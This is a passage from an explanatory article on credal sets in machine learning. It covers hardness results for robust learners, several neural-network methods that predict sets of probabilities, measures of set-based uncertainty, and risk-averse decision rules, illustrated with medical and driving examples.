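| Ball | Ball | Equations whose outcome coefficients depend on the arm | No |

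A simplex is the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. The probability distributions over a finite list of outcomes form a simplex, so the third row rules out a very natural case. When the arms form a simplex, the learner needs to consider only its corners. A simplex in n dimensions has n + 1 corners, while a cube has 2ⁿ.

The proof for the cube uses a known hard problem: dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Each corner of the cube represents one division, and Kosoy and Pathak construct a hypothesis under which an arm's guaranteed reward rises with the number of links between its two groups. Finding the best arm is then hard even for an agent that knows the true hypothesis. A fast learner could be used to find that arm by simulating the environment and observing which arms the learner settles on.

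Learning can be hard even when planning is easy. In another of their constructions, each hypothesis corresponds to a group of k points in a network, and the best arm is to name that group. But the environment can show the learner the same network in every round, which is consistent with every hypothesis whose k points are all linked to one another. To earn nearly the guaranteed reward, the learner has to find such a group, which is another well-known hard problem. When Appel and Kosoy published their bound, it was still unknown whether a fast learner with √T regret exists for the robust tasks with S states and A actions.

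## 2023 to 2026: neural networks that predict sets of probabilities

The robust learners in the last section work with hypotheses that can be written as a list or a few linear equations. But ResNet50, a common image classifier, has about 25.6 million weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and the exact methods for credal sets don't scale to that size.

The naive credal classifier can update every prior exactly because it only has to add counts, such as the number of flu patients with a fever. Photographs almost never repeat pixel for pixel, so an image classifier has nothing similar to count. Bayes' theorem defines a posterior over its weights, but that posterior has no usable formula, so even a single prior requires an approximation. Giving every weight its own credal set would multiply the combinations to search, as in credal networks, but with millions of sets instead of 20. It is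 also unclear which priors over weights would express ignorance. Walley's model lets the prior share of each class range from 0 to 1, but a range of values for one weight has no such clear meaning.

Researchers have therefore mostly switched from credal sets over a network's weights to credal sets over its predictions, and they use training or calibration to determine which distributions belong to the set. Kaizheng Wang is the lead author of much of this work. Most of the figures below come from researchers' tests of their own methods.

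### Several priors, updated approximately

In 2023, Michele Caprio and colleagues proposed the method closest to full Bayesian updating, now called credal Bayesian deep learning. They start with several priors over the weights and several likelihoods, update every prior under every likelihood, and keep all the results. Three priors and two likelihoods give six posteriors, each a Bayesian neural network. The posteriors are approximate, so Gong and Meng's proof that full Bayesian updating avoids sure loss doesn't cover them. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues write in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* that the method needs about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks, which they consider a serious limit on its use.

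A cheaper relative brings back the counts. In Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin (2025), in *Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications*, each network estimates how typical a new input would be of class j and multiplies that by the number of training examples in the class. The result is a virtual count v_j, which updates a uniform Dirichlet prior over K classes:

P(class j) = (1 + v_j) / (K + Σ v).

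Networks trained from different random seeds give different virtual counts and so different likelihoods. The method updates the same prior under each likelihood and keeps every posterior, so the variation in its credal set comes from the likelihoods instead of the prior.

Under this formula, if an input resembles nothing in the training data, all virtual counts approach zero and every network's prediction approaches 1/K, so the set shrinks towards the uniform distribution. Walley's model without data instead gives each class an interval from 0 to 1. Caprio and colleagues nevertheless report state-of-the-art detection of unfamiliar inputs, presumably because their networks give different estimates of how unfamiliar such inputs are.

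### Intervals from an ensemble

A deep ensemble consists of several copies of a network, each trained from different random starting weights. The usual practice is to average their predictions. The credal wrapper instead takes the lowest and highest probability that any network gives to each class. Suppose three networks assess the same patient:

| | Flu | Cold | Pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
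| Network 2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Network 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Interval | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.4 | 0.1 to 0.3 |

The wrapper's credal set, often called a box, contains every distribution that respects these intervals. One of them, (0.5, 0.2, 0.3), lies outside the convex hull, the smaller set of all weighted averages of the three predictions. A weighted average gives flu a probability of 0.5 only if all the weight is on network 2, which gives pneumonia 0.1 rather than 0.3.

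In both sets, flu has a probability of at least 0.5 and a cold at most 0.4, so a classifier that uses maximality returns only flu. But the choice of set can change a decision. Suppose sending the patient home is worth 1 for flu, 0 for a cold and −1.8 for pneumonia, while admitting the patient is worth 0. The lower expectation of sending the patient home is 0.06 over the hull and −0.04 over the box. The maximin choice is therefore to send the patient home under the hull and to admit them under the box, although sending them home has a positive expected value under each of the three networks' predictions.

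When a user needs a single distribution, the wrapper takes the point the same fraction of the way up each interval, with the fraction chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Here the lower bounds add up to 0.7, and so do the widths, so the fraction is 0.3/0.7, or 0.43. This gives flu 0.59, a cold 0.23 and pneumonia 0.19, after rounding.

Ordinary training serves as the updating rule. Each run minimizes cross-entropy, the standard loss, and so searches for a maximum-likelihood model, the network that gives the training labels the highest probability. The set contains more than one distribution only because different runs produce different networks. Relative-likelihood predictors instead admit networks according to how well they fit, which is a likelihood cut. Adding networks can widen the intervals but never narrow them, so caution depends partly on how much computing is available, as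 it did for reward learners that planned for the worst of their samples.

### Training a network to output bounds

Credal deep ensembles, from 2024, train each network to predict intervals directly. The last layer outputs a midpoint m and a half-width h for each class's raw score. The lower probability of class i is

exp(m_i − h_i) / [exp(m_i − h_i) + Σ exp(m_k)],

where the sum runs over the other classes, and the upper probability uses m_i + h_i instead. Averaging the intervals of five networks gives the final prediction.

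One part of the loss trains the upper bounds on every image in a batch, as if future data will resemble the training data. The other part trains the lower bounds only on the fraction τ of images with the highest loss (0.5 by default), as if hard cases will become more common. This second part is the CVaR of the training loss.

On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten classes, these ensembles were right 93.7% of the time, against 93.3% for ordinary ensembles. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the figures were about 79.5% and 75.8%. Wang and colleagues also tested whether the networks were less certain about unfamiliar images. The detection score is the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one, so guessing scores 50%. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and shown house numbers, this score rose from 89.6% to 96.6%. On a harder test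 with ImageNet photos, it rose only from 65.0% to 67.8%. The extra outputs add about two million weights to ResNet50 and 0.2 milliseconds per image.

The width of the intervals depends heavily on τ. The tests measured width by the entropy gap, the difference between the highest and lowest entropy of the distributions in the set. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads its probability. With the same training data, the average gap on familiar CIFAR-10 images was 0.36 at τ = 0.5 and 0.02 at τ = 0.97. At τ = 1, each interval shrank to a single number. Detection scores barely changed between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.97, because they depend only on how the images rank by uncertainty. A maximin decision depends on the bounds themselves, so a detection test can't show which τ makes them trustworthy.

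Credal-set interval networks also output probability intervals, but they give each weight a range and carry the ranges through the network by interval arithmetic. These ranges are also learned in training rather than derived by updating a set of priors.

### Training for different worst cases

Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, return to ordinary networks but give each one a different τ. Each network minimises its average loss over the hardest fraction τ of every batch, so a lower τ trains it for a larger departure from the training data. With five networks, the values of τ are 0.5, 0.625, 0.75, 0.875 and 1. The ensemble's predictions form a box in the usual way.

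The table shows how well ensembles of 20 networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected unfamiliar images, which were either scenes from Places365 or photos from CIFAR-100.

| Method | Scenes | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | 88.5% | 88.0% |
| Ordinary ensemble | 90.0% | 90.6% |
| Credal wrapper | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Credal deep ensemble | 91.8% | 91.2% |
| Robustly trained ensemble | 92.7% | 92.5% |

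The method closest to full Bayesian updating did worst. On CIFAR-100, robust training without a credal set scored 91.6%, so robust training and the credal set each contributed about one point of the gain over an ordinary ensemble. Robust training also raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 95.7% to 96.4%.

One test used medical images of tissue from clinics and scanners that were absent from training. If a classifier estimates its uncertainty well, referring its most uncertain cases to a doctor should raise its accuracy on the rest. As they referred more cases, the robust ensemble became more accurate and the credal deep ensemble became less accurate.

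Training five networks took 6,568 seconds with the robust method and 6,260 without it. Running them on the test images took 1.9 seconds, and calculating the entropy gaps took another 116. A method that used the convex hull took 308 seconds for the same calculation. The box also detected unfamiliar images slightly better than the hull. On images of clothing, for example, the box scored 95.1% and the hull 94.1% with five networks, and 96.4% and 96.0% with 20.

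### Sets with a coverage guarantee

None of these sets is guaranteed to contain the true distribution at a known rate. Conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past errors to decide how large a prediction set should be, can provide that guarantee. Javanmardi, Stutz and Hüllermeier apply it in *Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* to examples whose labels are themselves distributions, such as photos that many people have labelled. They hold back some of these examples and measure how far the network's prediction is from the human distribution on each. With 99 held-out examples and an allowed error rate of 10%, they use the 90th smallest distance as a radius. The credal set for a new input contains every distribution within that radius of the network's prediction.

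The set then contains the true distribution with a probability of at least 90%, however poor the network is. This guarantee requires that the held-out examples be labelled with their true distributions and that the new input be exchangeable with them (roughly, drawn from the same source). The method calibrates the set on past errors instead of using an updating rule. More held-out data makes the radius more reliable, but shrinking it requires a better network.

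The guarantee holds on average over inputs, and a fixed radius makes no allowance for unfamiliar inputs. Javanmardi and colleagues therefore also use networks that predict a distribution over distributions, whose spread varies with the input. They illustrate the difference with three pairs of sentences for which people had judged whether one sentence follows from the other. At an allowed error rate of 20%, the fixed-radius sets covered 24%, 33% and 31% of all possible distributions, and the adaptive sets covered 6%, 47% and 8%. Neither guarantee holds if new inputs come from a different source. Suitable labels are also scarce, and annotators' votes only approximate the true distribution.

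Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, score how well each label fits the input and keep every distribution whose average score reaches a threshold. This is a single linear constraint, so the set is always closed and convex. From it they derive the smallest group of labels whose lower probability reaches a chosen level. For the patient above, a level of 0.7 would return both flu and a cold, because pneumonia could have a probability of 0.3. Maximality returns only flu, because it selects for the most probable label rather than for a group likely enough to contain the true one. A prediction can therefore be indeterminate under their method but settled under maximality.

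### One network in place of five

An ensemble must run every network for each prediction. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2025) train another network to copy the probability intervals of a five-network ensemble, so that it can be used alone. For K classes, it outputs K central probabilities, K interval widths and one fraction that sets where the central probabilities lie within their intervals. This network took 2.26 seconds to process the test images, while each of the ensemble's five networks took 2.22 seconds.

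With the VGG16 architecture, the copy classified 92.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 91.8% for a single ordinary network and 93.5% for the ensemble. Its detection score on house numbers was 93.6%, compared with 90.0% for the ensemble. Part of this lead may come from the choice of measure, because the test used the entropy gap for the copy and a different measure for the ensemble. The copy's predicted probabilities were much less reliable, with an average calibration error of 6.7% instead of 1.5%.

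Enlarging the original ensemble to as many as 30 networks did not clearly improve the copy's detection scores. Problems with 100 or 1,000 classes remain future work, because most classes then have probabilities near zero, which could destabilise training. The copy cannot measure disagreement between networks on a new input, so it has to extrapolate the interval widths from its training images.

The methods compare as follows:

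| Method | In place of an exact updating rule | Networks to train | Passes per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credal Bayesian deep learning | Approximate Bayes for each prior and likelihood | One Bayesian network per pair | Several per network |
| Credal wrapper | Ordinary training from different starts | Usually 5 to 20 | One per network |
| Credal deep ensemble | A loss with optimistic and pessimistic parts | 5 | 5 |
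| Robustly trained ensemble | Training on different shares of hard examples | 5 to 20 | One per network |
| Conformal set | Errors on held-out examples | 1 | 1 |
| Distilled network | Copying an ensemble's intervals | 5, then 1 more | 1 |

### How to measure a set's uncertainty

Ranking inputs by uncertainty requires reducing each credal set to one number, and researchers disagree about how to do this. The most common choice is the entropy gap. For the patient above, entropy ranges from 1.16 to 1.50 bits over the box, so the gap is 0.34 bits.

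The gap depends on where the set lies as well as on its size. With two classes, a probability interval from 0.4 to 0.6 has a gap of 0.03 bits and one from 0 to 0.2 has a gap of 0.72 bits. The second therefore counts as far more uncertain, even though it shows which class is more probable and the first doesn't. The intervals from 0 to 0.5 and from 0 to 1 both have a gap of exactly 1 bit, although the second represents complete ignorance. González-García, Chau and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of Credal Uncertainty*, object that the gap is merely a difference between two entropies and has no clear meaning of its own.

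Earlier work found the volume of a credal set to be of limited use as an alternative measure of uncertainty when there are more than two classes. One difficulty is that with ten classes, the convex hull of five predictions has zero volume however much the predictions disagree, just as a line has no area.

The generalised Hartley measure instead reflects how many labels the evidence leaves open. For the patient, the lower probabilities put 0.7 of the total on single diagnoses, 0.1 on "flu or cold", 0.1 on "cold or pneumonia" and 0.1 on all three together. Multiplying each part by the base-2 logarithm of its number of labels and adding the results gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 1.58 = 0.36. The calculation covers every subset of labels, so it becomes impractical with many classes.

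González-García and colleagues propose measuring uncertainty as half the largest distance between any two distributions in the set. Their main version uses total variation distance, the largest difference in the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. Networks 2 and 3 differ by 0.3 in the probability that the patient has a cold, and no two distributions in the box differ by more on any event, so the uncertainty is 0.15. Moving the set without changing its shape doesn't affect the result. For a convex hull of the networks' predictions, comparing each pair of predictions is enough to find the largest distance.

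On 59 data sets with at most ten classes, they referred the most uncertain cases first and averaged the accuracy on the remaining cases over all referral rates. The distance measure scored 86.8% and took 0.004 seconds on average, the Hartley measure scored 87.1% and took 8.7 seconds, and the entropy gap scored 79.5% and took 9.3 seconds. The distance measure depends on the two most extreme distributions, so one badly calibrated network can distort it.

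### Sets against distributions

An ensemble's predictions can also form a distribution over distributions, with equal weight on each network. Earlier comparisons between this representation and sets often used different networks for each, so one could score better just because its networks were better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty*, built both from the same predictions. They used ordinary ensembles, three kinds of ensemble that need less computation, and two approximate Bayesian methods, with 4 to 10 predictions per input and ten independent runs.

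The three measures for the equal-weight distribution were mutual information (the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy), the variance of each label's probability, and the Wasserstein distance to the closest single prediction. The three for the box were the entropy gap, the Hartley measure, and maximum mean imprecision, which is the largest gap between any event's upper and lower probabilities. Maximum mean imprecision is twice González-García and colleagues' distance measure, so both rank inputs in the same order.

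The table averages scores from the eight benchmarks in the main comparison, out of 14 in the full study. In four of the eight, the classifier referred uncertain cases, and in the other four it detected unfamiliar images. The benchmarks used small photos, tissue images and pictures of ships. Net wins are statistically significant wins minus losses against the other five measures, with a maximum of 120 for each kind of task.

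| Measure | Representation | Referral score | Net wins | Detection score | Net wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Distribution | 97.3% | −73 | 83.1% | −53 |
| Label variance | Distribution | 97.5% | −21 | 82.8% | −79 |
| Wasserstein distance | Distribution | 97.6% | 104 | 85.6% | 65 |
| Entropy gap | Box | 97.0% | −117 | 82.5% | −51 |
| Hartley measure | Box | 97.6% | 66 | 86.3% | 116 |
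| Maximum mean imprecision | Box | 97.6% | 41 | 84.7% | 2 |

Neither representation was better overall, since a measure for distributions came first at referral and a measure for sets came first at detection. On detection, the two best measures differed by only 0.7 points, while the best and worst measures for the same box differed by 3.8. Referral scores were close because the underlying networks were already accurate and different measures often rejected similar cases. The rankings also varied with the data. The entropy gap came last on both detection tests with ships but second when networks trained on small photos had to recognise clothing as unfamiliar.

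These results weaken some of the earlier evidence for credal sets. The tests of credal deep ensembles, robust training and distillation compared the entropy gap of a set with the mutual information of an ordinary ensemble. Both are weak measures here, so a better score for the set doesn't show that it is the better representation. Wang and colleagues didn't test Dirichlet models or convex hulls. Their tasks also reduce each set to one number, so they can't show whether sets lead to better maximin decisions or indeterminate predictions.

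### What the networks disagree about

The networks in an ordinary ensemble all learn from the same data and differ mainly in their random starting weights and other chance features of training. Wang and colleagues therefore object that the networks' disagreement mostly reflects this randomness and not the state of the evidence. The intervals in Walley's model narrow at a known rate as data arrive, but no formula connects an ensemble's disagreement to the amount of data. Networks of the same design can also share a weakness and agree on a wrong answer. Ensembles of reward models raise the same concern.

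Still, detection scores around 90% show that the disagreement contains information. When networks start from different weights, their predictions tend to differ mainly where the data don't determine the answer.

It is less clear that robust training makes the disagreement more meaningful. In one test, a fifth of the training labels were wrong and the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100. Training on the hardest examples gave a detection score of 83.6%, compared with 78.9% when random examples got extra weight, so the choice of examples matters. But without label errors, raising the lowest τ from 0.5 to 0.9 in an ensemble of five barely changed the scores, which stayed at 91.6% for scenes and fell from 96.6% to 96.1% for house numbers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness. The small effect also suggests that the method's success depends little on how large a change in the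 data the networks are trained to handle.

Some uncertainty is lost before training starts. If seven of ten annotators label a photo "cat" and the training set records only "cat", training more networks cannot recover the disagreement. Wang and Chau (2026) make this point in *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* and propose using a credal set as the label, which here would contain every distribution that gives "cat" a probability of at least 0.7. One network then has two output layers. The first is trained to minimise its highest loss over the set, and the second to minimise its lowest. The loss is highest when the remaining 0.3 goes to the class with the lowest predicted probability, and lowest when it goes to the class with the highest. The predicted set consists of all mixtures of the two outputs, so a prediction needs only one pass through the network.

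The spread between the outputs now comes from the evidence, but it reflects disagreement among the annotators, not their number. Seven votes out of ten produce the same label set as 700 out of 1,000, and a single vote produces a set with only one distribution. Walley's model would give "cat" a much narrower interval after 1,000 votes than after ten. With s = 1, its interval after a single vote for "cat" would run from 0.5 to 1.

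## 2012 to 2026: keeping only the models that fit the data well enough

The likelihood cut keeps only models whose likelihood is at least a fraction α of the best model's. An ensemble's credal set, by contrast, includes every network's prediction without testing whether the network fits the data well enough. Alessandro Antonucci, Marco Cattaneo and Giorgio Corani built classifiers using the likelihood cut in 2011 and 2012, and since 2025 researchers at LMU Munich have adapted it to neural networks.

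### What the cut gains

A learner that keeps only the models that fit the data well enough can start from complete ignorance and still learn from imperfect data. The health authority could not learn from its test results because the test was sometimes wrong and the authority updated every prior in a near-ignorant set.

Suppose the test is wrong for 1% of ill people and 1% of healthy people, and let q be the share of the population that is ill. Each test comes back negative with probability 0.99 − 0.98q, so ten negatives in a row are most probable at q = 0. A cut at α = 0.15 keeps values of q up to 0.175. With a perfect test the limit would be 0.173, so a small error rate barely changes it.

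The cut also helps with zero counts. *Likelihood-Based Naive Credal Classifier* (Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, 2011) gives an example that fits the clinic from earlier. All 50 flu patients in the records had a fever and none had a rash. Of the 50 cold patients, one had a fever and one had a rash. A new patient has both symptoms. The original naive credal classifier returns both diagnoses, because flu has never occurred with a rash and so cannot dominate.

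Antonucci and colleagues' classifier treats the new patient as one more observation, with the diagnosis missing. This patient has a fever and a rash, which is easiest to explain if flu patients occasionally have rashes. Models that allow for such rashes therefore gain likelihood, and the classifier returns only flu for any α of at least 0.22.

The cut did not make the predictions more accurate. Antonucci and colleagues compared it with a version of the naive credal classifier that leaves out the most extreme priors, using settings at which both methods returned a single class equally often. On simulated data with 25 training cases, each method returned a single class 90.1% of the time and was right in 90.4% of those cases. Naive Bayes was right 52.8% of the time on the cases where the cut returned more than one class, and 54.5% on those where the other method did, so the two methods returned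 several classes for roughly the same hard cases.

*Likelihood-Based Robust Classification with Bayesian Networks* (Antonucci, Cattaneo and Corani, 2012) extended the method to Bayesian networks of any shape, which no credal classifier had handled before. The classifier learns the graph from data, keeps every assignment of probabilities whose relative likelihood is at least α, and applies maximality to the classes. For example, if two of three feverish patients had flu and one had a cold, the best model gives flu a probability of 2/3. A model with even odds has a relative likelihood of (1/2)³ / (4/27), or 0.84, so the classifier returns both diagnoses unless α is higher than 0.84.

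An approximate formula gives the highest likelihood any model can reach for each ratio between two classes' probabilities. Comparing two classes therefore requires searching over only one number, however large the graph. On seven small data sets with α = 0.15, the classifier generally returned a single class for about 90% of cases or more. An ordinary Bayesian network was significantly less accurate on the remaining cases than on these. When there were more than two classes, an indeterminate prediction contained 58% of the classes on average and included the true class 84% of the time.

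### Six heads in ten tosses

Suppose a coin lands heads 6 times in 10. A model with probability θ of heads has likelihood θ⁶(1 − θ)⁴, which is highest at θ = 0.6. A fair coin's relative likelihood is

0.5¹⁰ / (0.6⁶ × 0.4⁴) = 0.82.

A cut at α = 0.9 therefore excludes the fair coin, and a cut at 0.8 keeps it. If the coin is fair, the stricter cut has excluded the true model because of one extra head. The table compares the cut with Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model.

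| Method | 6 heads in 10 | 600 heads in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Cut, α = 0.9 | 0.53 to 0.67 | 0.593 to 0.607 |
| Cut, α = 0.8 | 0.49 to 0.70 | 0.590 to 0.610 |
| Cut, α = 0.15 | 0.30 to 0.85 | 0.570 to 0.630 |
| Walley's model, s = 2 | 0.50 to 0.67 | 0.599 to 0.601 |

With a hundred times as much data, the cut's intervals become about ten times narrower, while Walley's become more than 80 times narrower. The rates differ because Walley's intervals measure how much the answer still depends on the prior, while the cut's measure how far the observed frequency might be from the true probability. If the credal set is supposed to contain the true distribution, the cut's intervals are the relevant ones. The drawback is that the classifier stays indeterminate for longer, as Antonucci and colleagues saw in their simulations.

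### Networks that stop early

We can check every value of θ for a coin, but a neural network has millions of weights, so we can't list every setting that fits the data well enough. In *Credal Prediction based on Relative Likelihood*, Löhr, Hofman and colleagues (2025) approximate the full set with 20 networks.

The method first trains one network as well as possible and treats it as the best-fitting model. It then spreads target fractions evenly between a chosen α and 1, and trains each further network only until its likelihood reaches its own fraction of the best network's. For a new image, the networks' predictions define a box, as in the credal wrapper.

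Early stopping alone would not produce enough variety, because freshly initialised networks all start close to the uniform distribution. Löhr and colleagues therefore add 100 to one class's raw score in each network before training. One network starts by assigning a probability of almost 1 to "cat" for every image, another does the same for "ship", and so on. At first the set covers every possible distribution, and it shrinks as the networks are trained.

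Löhr and colleagues evaluate the sets with two measures. Coverage is the share of inputs whose true distribution lies inside the credal set. Efficiency is 1 minus the average width of the class intervals, so a single distribution scores 100% and the set of all distributions scores 0%. The true distributions come from many annotators' votes. ChaosNLI has 100 judgements on each pair of sentences, CIFAR-10 has about 51 labels for each test photo, and QualityMRI has radiologists' quality ratings for 310 scans.

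The last column of the table gives the detection score for photos of house numbers, where guessing scores 50%.

| α | ChaosNLI: coverage, efficiency | CIFAR-10: coverage, efficiency | QualityMRI: coverage, efficiency | Detection of house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24.6%, 75.7% | 49.8%, 95.0% | 50.0%, 52.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.8 | 41.0%, 63.1% | 58.1%, 89.4% | 61.3%, 41.7% | 90.6% |
| 0.6 | 55.9%, 48.8% | 63.4%, 86.2% | 67.7%, 36.0% | 86.2% |
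| 0.4 | 70.7%, 35.8% | 68.0%, 82.4% | 74.7%, 29.3% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 85.1%, 31.2% | 75.4%, 76.6% | 79.6%, 26.1% | 58.2% |

In theory, only the best model should remain at α = 1, but 20 networks trained to the same likelihood still differ, so the set resembles that of an ordinary ensemble. On CIFAR-10, the credal wrapper had 45.0% coverage and 96.3% efficiency.

Lowering α raises coverage on all three data sets, but it ruins the detection of unfamiliar images. A network that stopped training early still favours the class it started with, whatever the image shows, so the intervals widen even on familiar images. On ordinary CIFAR-10 photos, the average interval is 0.05 wide at α = 1 and 0.23 wide at α = 0.2. Unfamiliar images, such as house numbers, can't stand out as uncertain if the familiar ones look uncertain too. At α = 0, every image would get the set of all distributions, and detection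 would be no better than chance. Coverage still improves as the sets grow because it is measured without comparing one image with another.

The best α therefore depends on the use. A high α suits a system that only has to refer unusual inputs to a person, while a maximin planner benefits more from the greater coverage of a lower α.

The α in these experiments must also differ from the coin's α. It must be a fraction of something like the average likelihood per photo, which is a far looser test than a fraction of the likelihood of all the data. At α = 0.2, the CIFAR-10 network that stopped earliest was right on 49% of test photos, and the best-fitting network was right on 93.5%. If α applied to the likelihood of all 50,000 training photos together, a network would pass only if its average log-likelihood per photo was within about 0.00003 of the best, and the 49% network would miss that by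 an enormous margin.

### Shifting one network's scores

Training 20 networks is impractical for very large models. Hofman, Löhr and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration*, use one trained network and deliberately make its predictions worse. They add the same constant t to its raw score for one class on every training example, and find the lowest and highest t that keep the likelihood above α times its original value. Doing this for each of the K classes means solving 2K small convex problems.

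Suppose the permitted shifts for "cat" run from −0.5 to 0.4. Adding a shift t to the score multiplies the odds of "cat" by e^t. If the network gives a new photo a 0.7 probability of being a cat, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.78.

The method needs no training beyond the original network, whereas competing methods often train ten or more networks. Hofman and colleagues report that it reduces computation by orders of magnitude. It can therefore produce credal sets for models that few people could retrain. They applied it to CLIP, which matches images with text and was trained on 400 million pairs, and to TabPFN, which classifies rows of a table from examples without changing its weights. TabPFN improved faster when it was given labels for the cases with the most epistemic uncertainty than when it was given labels for randomly chosen cases.

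However, the permitted shifts are the same for every input, so the width of an interval depends only on the probability the network gives. If the network mistakes a house number for a cat with probability 0.99, the interval runs from 0.984 to 0.993, as it would for a real cat given the same probability. This probably explains why the method detected unfamiliar images somewhat less well than the ensembles did. The shifts also change only one class's score at a time. Changing all the scores together would explore more models, but finding the lower bounds would no longer be a convex problem.

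### A separate set for each input

*Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Hofman and colleagues, October 2026) applies the cutoff around each input instead of to the whole network. Its method, CreWare, again needs only one trained network. It uses the network's embedding of an image, which is the list of numbers from which the last layer makes its prediction.

For a new image, CreWare finds the 200 training images with the closest embeddings and gives each a weight between 0 and 1, which is higher the closer it is. Adding up the weights for class k gives the local evidence e_k, and adding up all of them gives the total evidence e. The best local estimate of the probability of class k is p̂_k = e_k/e. The method then treats the weights as if they were counts of coin tosses and applies the cut. A distribution p passes if

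Σ p̂_k log(p̂_k / p_k) ≤ log(1/α) / e.

The left-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p is from the local estimate. The right-hand side is the radius of the set, which shrinks as evidence accumulates. Suppose the local estimate is 0.6 for one of two classes and α = 0.8. With a total evidence of 10, the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.70, as in the coin example. It runs from 0.28 to 0.87 with a total evidence of 1, and from 0.57 to 0.63 with 100. If the new image resembles nothing in the training data, the set approaches the set of all distributions.

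As Löhr and colleagues corrupted images of blood cells more severely, accuracy fell and CreWare's sets grew, while those of the other credal methods barely changed. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, CreWare's detection score was 98.0% on house numbers and 93.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 97.2% and 91.8% for the best of the six other credal methods.

The gap was much larger for a network trained on blood cells and tested on breast scans, where CreWare scored 98.3% and no other method scored above 9.5%. A score that far below 50% means the other methods were usually more certain about the breast scans than about the blood cells.

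Training CreWare also took only about a tenth of the computation needed for the ensembles. A prediction needs one pass through the network and a comparison with the stored embeddings, of which there were 45,000 for CIFAR-10. Replacing them with 1,000 cluster centres left the detection scores largely unchanged. If the embeddings stay fixed, new labelled images add to the evidence, so their order doesn't matter.

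### Guarding against ignorance and bad luck

Maximin over expected losses guards against ignorance, but once the probabilities are known, it accepts a severe risk that is worthwhile on average. CVaR guards against the bad tail but takes the probabilities as given. Löhr and colleagues combine them. Their rule chooses the prediction or action that minimises

max over q in the credal set of E_q[max(0, loss − v)].

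Only the part of a loss above the threshold v counts. The method tests 100 values of v on held-out data and keeps the one whose predictions have the lowest CVaR at the chosen τ.

A simulated hospital shows the effect. Sending a patient home has a loss of 0 if the patient is healthy and 20 if the patient has sepsis. The corresponding losses are 6 and 14 for flu treatment, and 8 and 2 for intensive care. With v = 5, a patient known to be either healthy or septic, and a probability of sepsis of exactly 0.02, the expected excess over v is 0.3 for sending the patient home, 1.2 for flu treatment and 2.9 for intensive care, so the patient goes home. If the evidence is thin and the probability could be anything from 0 to 0.3, the worst-case figures are 4.5, 3.4 and 3.0, so the patient goes to intensive care.

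Several older rules are special cases, including the statistician Abraham Wald's minimax rule, which uses no probabilities and picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad.

| α | τ | What the rule becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | The maximum-likelihood prediction |
| 1 | below 1 | CVaR under the best local estimate |
| below 1 | 1 | Maximin over the credal set |
| below 1 | approaching 0 | Wald's rule, over outcomes that the set allows |
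| approaching 0 | any | Wald's rule, over all outcomes |

In the full hospital simulation, the training data contained about 6 septic patients with unusual symptoms, where the natural rate would have produced about 120. Compared with an ordinary network that minimised expected cost, the rule with CreWare's sets cut the CVaR of the cost from 10.2 to 6.7 but raised the mean cost from 1.63 to 1.97. Applying the same rule to the network's single estimate, or to the credal wrapper's sets, also reduced the tail cost, but it sent nearly every patient to intensive care and roughly tripled the mean cost. CreWare's sets help most where data are scarcest. With 30 of the unusual cases in the training data, the wrapper's sets did slightly better, with a CVaR of 6.36 against 6.49.

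Löhr and colleagues also tested the rule on images of tissue, with τ from 0.01 to 0.2 and five levels of corruption. The loss was the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true class, which is very large for a confident mistake. With the rule, CreWare's CVaR was no higher than that of the credal wrapper with the same rule, or that of two methods that train the network itself to minimise CVaR. Its mean loss was slightly higher on clean images and lower on badly corrupted ones. When they used the Brier score, which cannot exceed 2, the advantage grew less with corruption.

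CVaR alone is a poor guide to quality. As α approaches 0, the prediction for every image approaches the uniform distribution. Uniform predictions do well on CVaR because they are never confidently wrong, but they are useless to a doctor.

### A shortcut that crashes in a quarter of drives

The clearest test of the credal set is a small driving task. A car receives a reward of 40 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for each step. The direct road takes 8 steps and crosses three hazardous cells, each of which causes a crash with probability 0.1, so the car crashes on about 27% of drives along it (1 − 0.9³). A crash subtracts 8 from the reward and ends the drive. The detour takes 26 steps and never causes a crash. The average total reward is 20.4 for the direct road and 14 for the detour, so an agent that maximizes average reward should take the direct road.

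The agents plan from a fixed record of past visits. The record contains 1,000 visits to each ordinary cell but only between 1 and 50 to each hazardous one. Löhr and colleagues compared three agents over 150 such records, with 1,000 drives for each:

- The first maximised the average reward under the observed crash rates. It almost always drove through the hazard.
- The second used the same observed rates but minimised CVaR at τ = 0.1. It took the detour once the record contained enough crashes, and drove into the hazard before that.
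- The third applied the new rule to a credal set for each cell, with α = 0.15. It never crashed.

The second agent fails because it estimates a crash rate of 0 for hazardous cells with no recorded crashes, and CVaR cannot raise that estimate. A hazardous cell with eight recorded visits has a 43% chance of showing no crashes.

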